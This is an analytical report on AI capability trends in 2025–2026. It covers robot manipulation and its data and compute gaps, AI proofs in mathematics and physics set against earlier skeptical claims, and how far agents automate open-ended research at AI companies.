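The most prominent recent result comes from working production lines at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed and put them in sorted containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands while a second model kept track of the workflow. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

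A robot that handles brackets with 96% reliability gets 40 of every 1,000 wrong. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the reliability of specialized warehouse robots exceeds 99% and may reach 99.9%. In both cases, the company controls the robot's surroundings.

Homes are harder because nobody arranges them around a robot. Physical Intelligence reports that a model trained on data from about 104 homes tidied bedrooms in new homes nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. Both results come from the company's own tests. For most other household tasks, Rivière and Denain found almost no evidence that a robot's skill carries over to new rooms or objects.

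### Have developers used enough compute?

Developers have used far less compute on robots than on language models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models for robot manipulation took about 1% of the training compute of the largest AI models in other fields. This estimate includes all training of any parameter that affects the robot's movements, even earlier training on text and pictures. Training on robotics alone took much less. The most Epoch AI found was about 10^23 FLOP, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. That is a third of what GPT-3 took in 2020 and one 5,000th of Grok 4's total.

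Epoch AI's trend line shows compute for leading robot models growing about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, so a hundredfold gap amounts to about three years of growth. The gap was smaller in 2019, when the robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube took nearly half as much compute as GPT-2, a language model also built by OpenAI.

Epoch AI infers that robot developers couldn't use more compute effectively, probably because of scarce data and hardware limits. A shortage of chips can't explain the gap with language models, because many of the best robot models come from companies that also train much larger models. If the data and hardware limits eased, developers could increase robot compute a hundredfold without waiting for new chips, and robots could improve quickly.

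Speed is another reason to keep robot models small. A robot has to react quickly when an object slips, and large models are slower and more expensive to run. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, puts most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion parameters, while the leading language models have trillions.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, by the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of remote-controlled robot demonstrations Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. If developers kept collecting one year of data per year, they would need 100,000 years to match the text and images.

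Other kinds of recording come in larger amounts, and developers have collected much more since:

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest remote-controlled set in Goldberg's estimate | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Xiaomi, people using hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics, robots sorting parcels | about 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist AI's GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist AI's GEN-1 | over 500,000 | over 57 |
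| Dyna Robotics, video of people | 1 million | 114 |
| Text and images for a vision-language model | about 880 million | 100,000 |

According to the investment firm Activant Capital, GEN-0's data set was about ten times as large as any earlier one in robotics. GEN-1 followed five months later with nearly twice as much data. At that rate of growth, Generalist AI would reach 100,000 years of data in about five years, though this extrapolates from only two figures. Collecting that much data, about 880 million hours, would cost nearly $18 billion in wages alone at an assumed $20 an hour.

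Robots may not need that much data. By age 30, a person has been awake for about 175,000 hours, a third of GEN-1's total, and can handle almost anything in a kitchen. So people either learn more from each hour or get information that the recordings lack.

Robot data has to cover many combinations of physical conditions because, as Nie and colleagues point out, the conditions multiply. Ten object positions, ten camera angles, ten levels of clutter, ten materials and ten robot bodies make 100,000 combinations. Changing the robot's body has become easier, though. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of its models can adapt to a completely new robot with a few hours of data.

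### What do the ways round it cost?

Remote control gives the most directly usable data, because it records the robot's own joints along with what its cameras see. But every hour of data requires a robot and a skilled operator. Rivière and Denain report that Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations for an easy version of shoelace tying, at which the robot succeeded only 70% of the time, and 3,000 for a messy version, at which it succeeded only 40% of the time. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, remote-controlled recordings also tend to repeat a narrow range of tasks and places.

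Collecting data with hand-held grippers is cheaper because it doesn't require a robot. Xiaomi gathered about 14 times as many hours with them as on its own robots, and an AI model labeled the whole collection in about two weeks. The gripper data seems to transfer well to robots once the model has also trained on some data from real robots. With an average of less than ten hours of extra data per task, Xiaomi's model averaged 75% on four difficult tasks, while Physical Intelligence's π0.5 averaged 40%.

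Existing video of people is even cheaper. Goldberg estimated that YouTube held about 35,000 years of video, but doubted that software could recover finger movements from it precisely enough to train robots. The gains from human video described in the previous section suggest that robots can benefit from less precise information, although the models trained on that video still needed robot data afterwards.

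Simulation turns compute into data. NVIDIA used world models to generate training data for its robot model GR00T N1, and the largest of them took about 3×10^24 FLOP, roughly 20 times as much as GR00T N1. Simulated practice works well for walking, flying and backflips, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects, because grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that are extremely hard to measure. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

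Robots can also collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, recorded its 22 years of data while its machines sorted over 100 million parcels. But data collected this way covers only work that robots can already do. Goldberg therefore proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for a first job, then extending them to related skills. This is how Ambi moved from sorting parcels to stacking them.

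Developers can pay for more of all five kinds of data, but few of the recordings include what fingers feel.

### Does dexterity need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and now works on warehouse robots, thinks the current approach to teaching humanoid robots dexterity will fail because it leaves out touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he notes that learning from data succeeded in speech recognition, image recognition and language, where people already had ways to record the signal and play it back to someone else. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of speech a listener needs, and speech recognition programs still prepare sound in similar ways. Nobody has comparable technology for touch. Figure and Tesla were nevertheless training humanoid robots mainly on video of people, which Brooks thinks leaves out essential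 information.

To show how much people rely on touch, Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, she made many failed attempts and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

Brooks concluded in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in March that the problem would take a few years, according to Scientific American.

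The match experiment also supports a reply to Brooks, that touch may matter more for speed and reliability than for whether a task is possible at all. The woman did light the match, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. Benjie Holson, who set the household challenges, called turning a key "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Physical Intelligence's robot has used a key to open a lockbox and a door, though it took about five times as long as a person and had probably trained on those locks. Cameras can also supply some of the missing information, as the wrist camera did in the peg experiments.

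Results with humanlike hands fit Brooks's view better. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's own figures for the model, which was released in July 2026. A humanoid with multi-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 44% of attempts to tie a trash bag. A two-armed robot with simple grippers had a 74% success rate at ordinary picking and placing. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread, which people probably do largely by feel. But hands with many joints are also harder to control, so these tests can't show how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of touch.

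If Brooks is right, the success of robots trained on video alone would level off, as it does for Task D, the hypothetical task that more compute doesn't improve. Developers could raise that limit with better sensors and new recordings. A group at MIT has built a glove with an attached robot hand whose sensors record touch while a person works. Collecting touch data on a large scale would be slow, however, because existing videos contain none.

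### Did the leading companies try?

Robots lag partly because of what companies chose to work on. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team five or six years ago and invested in specialist companies instead, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). OpenAI has since rebuilt a laboratory for humanoid robots. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing whether its Claude models could control a robot dog, and it later tried a drone.

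Google had plenty of compute and kept publishing robot models throughout this period, yet its robots still lagged far behind its language models. If other groups had put in more effort, some of today's data sets would probably have arrived sooner, but those groups would have faced the same shortage of data.

### Language models at the controls

In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* argued that robot scaling laws might underestimate future progress. Robot companies mostly scaled their own models on their own data, so a new frontier language model rarely improved their robots. But a sufficiently capable general model might control robots directly.

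OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next month. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and some brushes. After five iterations, it painted a remarkably good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports broader tests that followed in November, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

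The company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks using real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks and finds that language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve during that year, but it improved sharply in the three months that followed.

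These gains help distinguish between the explanations for the lag. Robot hands and the stock of robot recordings can't have changed much in three months, but the models controlling the robots did. The new models were probably better at spatial reasoning and correcting mistakes, skills they could have learned mostly from other kinds of data. In a small test on a two-armed robot, Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time at a difficult object-selection task when it controlled the movements from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional software. It succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier version of the task when it could only choose among ready-made movements from text descriptions.

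Under Epoch AI's counting rule, all of Astra's training compute counts toward a robot that Astra controls, so the hundredfold gap no longer applies to the best robot systems.

Inference compute has become a larger obstacle instead. Toropov's attempts cost about $5 each and needed adjustments for the model's slow responses. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes RoboColiseum, a simulated competition in which one set of runs averaged about half an hour per instruction. Language models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four language models lost to a specialized model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

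### A low slope or a missing input?

For picking, sorting and tidying, the evidence suggests that robots lagged because developers had used little compute on them and had few recordings. Success rose quickly once developers added more data or put a much larger general model in control. The gains from general models also seem to reflect a high threshold, because language models were of little use for controlling robots directly until they became capable enough. OpenAI may have changed the training data as well as the compute between versions of Astra, so we can't use Astra's gains to measure the slope of improvement with compute.

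The case for a low slope is stronger for tight fits and very high reliability, where the experiments in the previous section needed rapidly growing amounts of data. But the robots may have lacked information rather than practice. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without touch sensing on increasing amounts of data. If touch makes the failure rate fall faster with each tenfold increase in data, Brooks's missing input explains at least part of the shallow curves. If both curves are equally shallow, precise manipulation is probably harder to learn.

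## Did AI's results in mathematics refute the skeptics?

Mathematics is a cleaner test than robotics of whether language models can reason about unfamiliar problems, because it needs no hands, sensors or recordings of physical work. In 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. How far these proofs refute the skeptics depends on what each one claimed, since some were discussing models trained only to predict text and others AI of any kind.

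### What did the skeptics claim?

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that training ever larger neural networks might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that scaling laws didn't measure real comprehension. He recommended combining neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols.

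Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that long answers from language models are almost bound to go wrong, because each token has some chance of introducing an error the answer can't recover from. This is Ord's constant failure rate, with tokens in place of minutes. If the chance is 0.1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 90% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens is right only about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

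In June 2024, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, helped launch a prize for solving ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a new rule. He argued at the time that language models mostly retrieve and recombine memorized patterns, so they fail at simple problems unlike any in their training data, and that making them larger would not change this.

Researchers at Apple tested language models' reasoning directly. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school word problems and added irrelevant remarks, which lowered some models' scores by up to 65%. They suggested that language models copy steps from their training data and can't reason logically. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues found that even reasoning models failed completely at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles passed a certain complexity, although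 the models had tokens left.

Most of these claims were about models that had learned mainly by predicting text. The systems behind the 2026 results were also trained heavily with reinforcement learning, reasoned at length, used software tools, and sometimes worked in teams, so their success doesn't show that text training alone would have been enough. Results on Chollet's puzzles suggest it wouldn't have been. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76% in December 2024. By calling o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, Chollet gave up any broader doubt about AI but kept his claim about text training.

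### From word problems to the Riemann hypothesis

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that five years ago, all AI systems struggled with simple grade-school word problems. AI companies were still using such problems to test new models in 2024, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison. The next year, models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. Scientific American reported that AI had until then failed "spectacularly" at proofs of this kind.

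In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from research mathematics whose solutions they had not published. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in a second batch in June.

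The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In August 2026 Anthropic's staff asked an internal version of Claude to attempt it. Claude failed, but it raised a lower bound in a related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it does not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

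On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year someone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set of prize problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

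Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, so the proof is stronger evidence about the difficulty of what AI can help to prove than about what it can do alone. (A mathematician working without AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had also written a 900-page draft proof, which others are still checking.)

Claude had less help in refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis held that in the hardest cases, the number of steps grows exponentially with n for any method. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model found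 the core algorithm in that paper with no human input.

This result may be the stronger evidence against the claim that models only recombine what they have memorized. Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and many results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A model that merely repeated the literature would have supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

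Scores on broader tests rose too. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. At fivefold annual growth, training compute would have risen about 19-fold in those 22 months. Task A, the hypothetical task with a normal slope, would need about 39-fold growth to improve by the same amount. Some of the gain must come from better methods, longer reasoning and the use of tools, so these numbers don't measure the exam's slope, but they don't suggest that it is shallow.

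### Fifty calculations in physics

*Humanity's Last Exam* kept questions that the models of the time got wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did not filter its problems this way. It asked physicists for the hardest problems they could devise that had a definite answer, had no published solution and were relevant to current research. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. In one example, an agent has to find a paper on black holes in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically without failing at the points where the equations break down.

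Five AI agents attempted all 50 problems with web access:

| Agent | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 | 0.9 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 | 7.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 | 5.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 | 23 million |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $312 | $14.84 | 9.7 million |

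The costs are at list prices. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the physicists then found subtle errors in their own solutions.

DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as much as Astra and solved little more than half of the problems, so its failures weren't due to short answers. It still cost the least per solved problem. Cost per solved problem is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different models, and it leaves out the cost of checking which answers are right.

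Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems, including some that required formulas from papers it couldn't look up. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorized much of the physics literature. This partly supports Chollet's description of how language models work, but the models also had to adapt what they had memorized to new cases, which he had thought they couldn't do. The problems extended known results with known techniques, though, so they did not require great originality.

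### How many problems did OpenAI's model fail to solve?

A single success refutes a claim that AI can't do something, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds or how much compute it uses. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats AI's early results in research mathematics as an existence proof that leaves other questions open.

Announcements usually omit the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, and Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems the model had attempted. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that there had been about 500, which would make the success rate about 2%.

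OpenAI's release of October 6 is more informative. It contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000. That is a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues provide figures for stricter definitions of success:

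| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete proof in Lean, by October 10 | about 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Lean figure is a minimum, because OpenAI planned to add more formal proofs. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases.

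We can't compare the 9% with the rumored 2% to measure progress, because the problems were different. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the drop to 9% doesn't mean the model got worse. A developer can get almost any rate by choosing easier or harder problems.

### What do the rate and the cost imply about compute?

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

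The three-hour figure is for the successes. If each failed attempt also used three hours of compute, OpenAI used about 32 hours, or $1,100 to $11,000, for every problem on which the model made some progress. The failures may have used more compute if the model ran until it reached a limit, or less if it stopped early.

A success rate at one budget is a single point on an S-curve, so it doesn't show the slope. OpenAI would have to give the same model the same 4,000 problems with a different budget to find it. If success rises with inference compute along the curves from the hypothetical examples, ten times the budget would raise the rate from 9% to 48% if the problems are like Task A, and to 24% if they are like Task C, which has half the slope. The rate would stay at 9% if the remaining problems need an idea that the model can't find at any budget, as in Task D.

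The average cost of solved problems also underestimates the cost of those that remain, because the cheapest ones are solved first. The other figures released in 2026 show how wide the range is:

| Result | Reported compute or cost |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August | roughly $2,000 in tokens |
| Claude's bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, August | 31 million output tokens, about 60 agents, a day and a half |
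| OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, September | millions of dollars |
| Average result in OpenAI's release, October | three hours of ChatGPT Pro, very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* seems to give the $2,000 as a total, but Willison read it as the cost of each result. The figures for Claude come from Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) and exclude a failed initial run. The cost of Navier–Stokes, a Millennium problem about whether smooth fluid flow can break down, comes from an earlier report that Williams cites.

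The Navier–Stokes proof thus took thousands of times as much inference compute as the average October result, although OpenAI apparently used the same internal model for both. By this measure, the hardest problems in mathematics do need far more compute than ordinary open ones. But if the cost of a fixed level of capability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a proof like that would cost what the average October result did within about three to six years.

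A problem's importance is a poor predictor of these thresholds. The October results included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that one AI-made ranking lists as the most important in mathematics. That is at least 18% of the top-ranked problems that the model attempted, about twice the rate for the whole set. OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems, as it did for a major result on the Riemann zeta function that did not come from its standard procedure. Even so, the most famous problems as a group did not stay unsolved longer than the rest.

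### Was mathematics an unusually easy case?

If the steady-progress view is right, mathematics is an example of how AI gains hard capabilities. Until recently it looked like a weakness of language models, and Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people used to gloat about it. Models then went from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months, with no obvious slowdown as the problems got harder.

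The rival explanation is that mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check proofs, which helps in training. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that the October system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate. Outsiders can roughly estimate the failure rate from the number of problems attempted, but they still don't know how OpenAI trained the model.

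Some evidence counts against the narrowest version of this explanation. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model produced OpenAI's first widely noted research result, settling an 80-year-old problem about distances between points, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or built it to search through proof strategies. For the ten August results, the model translated its arguments into Lean only after it had found them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI also noted that the correctness of research proofs written in ordinary language is hard to establish without expert review.

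But a general-purpose model could still have been trained mostly on problems whose answers can be checked. Checking also helps after training, because it makes a low success rate useful. If the model had written a plausible proof for each of the 4,000 problems and an expert needed a week to check each one, finding the correct ones would take about 77 years of work. If the proofs are in Lean, a computer can do most of that checking. A 9% success rate is therefore a major achievement in mathematics, though it would be useless for an agent that books flights.

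In Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster compared the Navier–Stokes result to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov. The comparison fits both explanations. That victory changed how people thought about machines, yet for decades afterward chess programs could still only play chess. Deep Blue was built for chess, however, while the general training behind today's models also lets them write code and solve physics problems.

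Physics provides a partial test, because it uses much of the same mathematics but has fewer questions with checkable answers. Astra solved nearly all the concrete calculations, but Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. They attribute the difference to the work before a calculation, such as choosing the problem. We'd expect this difference if checkable answers matter a great deal, but physics could also be a few months behind. Astra's attempts at the end-to-end research tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026) cost $27 on average, nearly 12 times as much as its attempts at TheoPhysEval problems. The research tasks cost more partly because they are longer, so the difference doesn't show that research needs more compute for the same amount of human work.

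The results in mathematics therefore support the steady-progress view for difficult problems with checkable answers, but they are much weaker evidence for that view when nobody can check the work quickly.

### Which skeptical claims survived?

Current language models can solve new problems, so skeptics who say they can't are wrong. The models can also reason, if reasoning means producing valid arguments that nobody has produced before. If "genuine" reasoning instead refers to what happens inside the model, the proofs a model produces can't settle whether it reasons.

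LeCun's argument fails because models can notice and correct their mistakes. If each of the 31 million tokens behind Claude's August result had carried even a one-in-a-million chance of an irrecoverable error, Claude would have succeeded about once in 29 trillion attempts. The argument is still relevant to tasks in which an agent can't detect or undo its mistakes.

Marcus was wrong if he meant in his 2022 essay that neural networks were about to stop improving. His recommendation to combine them with rule-based programs has held up better, since Lean is such a program and mathematicians rely on it to confirm AI's longest proofs. Skeptics were also sometimes right about particular announcements. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems, but the model had only found solutions already in the literature.

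The failure that Shojaee and colleagues observed on harder puzzles resembles an ordinary limit on the difficulty of problems models can solve. Models still have such a limit, since roughly 3,600 problems had no result in October, but it has risen a long way since 2025.

Other doubts in this debate concern abilities outside mathematics, such as touch in Brooks's argument, and reliability and learning inside real organizations in Narayanan's. Williams suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, one of the tasks Narayanan said would be convincing.

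## Is open-ended research yielding as fast as problems with checkable answers?

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems that other people had already chosen, and a proof would settle each one. Much research is more open-ended, and someone has to decide what is worth finding out and what would count as an answer.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wonders whether removing repeated passages from the training text makes a model better. The work has five steps, and feedback arrives at very different speeds:

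| Step | In this example | When the researcher learns whether it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Does repeated text matter? | Months or years later, if at all |
| Designing a test | Train two small models that differ only in the repeated text | When a colleague spots a flaw, or when the results make no sense |
| Running it | Write the code, start the training, fix what breaks | Minutes to days |
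| Judging the result | Is a small improvement real, and would it hold for a large model? | Days for the first part, months for the second |
| Deciding what comes next | Scale up, repeat the test or drop the idea | Months, and only for the option chosen |

Running the test is mostly checkable, because a program can quickly mark much of the result right or wrong. Choosing the question and deciding what to do next take judgment, which people can assess only by asking experts or waiting to see what comes of it. Waiting is only a partial check, because if the researcher drops a good idea, no result will show that this was a mistake.

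### What did METR's judgment tasks find?

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar divide among agents working inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary might do.

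In November, Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment more directly, with tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. The designs are hard to check automatically because a good evaluation has to measure something that matters without being too easy or open to cheating. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments, where no experiment can show which grade is right. The models fell short of human performance.

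METR's ratings show that AI models are getting better at designing evaluations, but not how much more they need to improve. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. According to Newsroom America, however, METR's employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Both can be true if the bar is lower than being useful to METR. A count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs improve, because it gives no credit for designs that are better but still not useful.

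A zero is also less discouraging when there were few attempts. If models had submitted 20 designs and none was useful, their true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With five designs, it could be as high as 45%. People's designs must sometimes fail the same test, so their success rate matters as much as the models'.

The philosophy result is hard to interpret for a related reason: experts disagree with each other. If two experts prefer the same argument in 75% of pairs, a model that agrees with an expert in 70% of pairs is nearly as good as another expert, although 70% may sound poor.

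### Which research tasks do OpenAI's agents finish?

The most detailed data on agents in everyday research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), which sorts the output of the company's coding agents into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August, notably for technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

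That share is weak evidence about the agents' ability to plan, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A researcher can state a new direction in one sentence, while the code to test it may take thousands of lines. OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day in November. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these numbers, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

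OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examines where the agents' performance remains uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, mentioned earlier, is for tasks that researchers delegated to agents. In March the rate was 23%. The rate varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, which is writing software to run a finished model efficiently.

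If the two kinds of task are about equally long, this gap amounts to over a year of progress at METR's November rate. On a curve like METR's, with the steepness used earlier, going from 25% to 79% takes about four doublings of the time horizon.

The spread doesn't match the division between checkable tasks and judgment tasks very well. The agents did badly on inference code, even though a program can test whether it gives the right output at the required speed. Checking a training run takes some judgment about whether a chart looks wrong, although mistakes usually become apparent fairly soon. So agents can struggle with checkable work too, perhaps because it is complex or requires detailed knowledge of the company's systems.

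*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for a general explanation of why AI agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others. It tested hypotheses against transcripts of agents attempting METR's tasks and found little or no support for any of them, probably because of limits in the method and the data. A program scores all of those tasks, so the analysis can't show much about work that no program can score.

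OpenAI's averages also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The average is 45%. If the agents then improve to 85% and 35%, but four fifths of the delegated tasks are now hard, the average is still 45%. If researchers instead learn to delegate only what agents do well, the average rises even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI reports that its researchers are delegating more long and high-level tasks, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement. But the averages exclude tasks that researchers didn't think worth giving to an agent.

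OpenAI's September data on success probably also left out much of the open-ended work. An AI classifier estimated from each session whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. It is often unclear whether an agent has succeeded when the request is to suggest a promising experiment, but usually clear when the request is to fix a bug.

In that data, the agent needed at least one human intervention in over half of its successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Even a one-sentence intervention, such as "that result looks too good, check the data", may supply the judgment on which the whole task depends.

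OpenAI's goals reflect the difference between carrying out research and directing it. The company says it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What happens when only some steps get faster?

Some steps in research are already getting faster at OpenAI. In August, researchers who ran experiments ran more of them per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although OpenAI also had much more compute. The company also reports that fewer researchers came to sessions where other teams helped them fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding these sessions.

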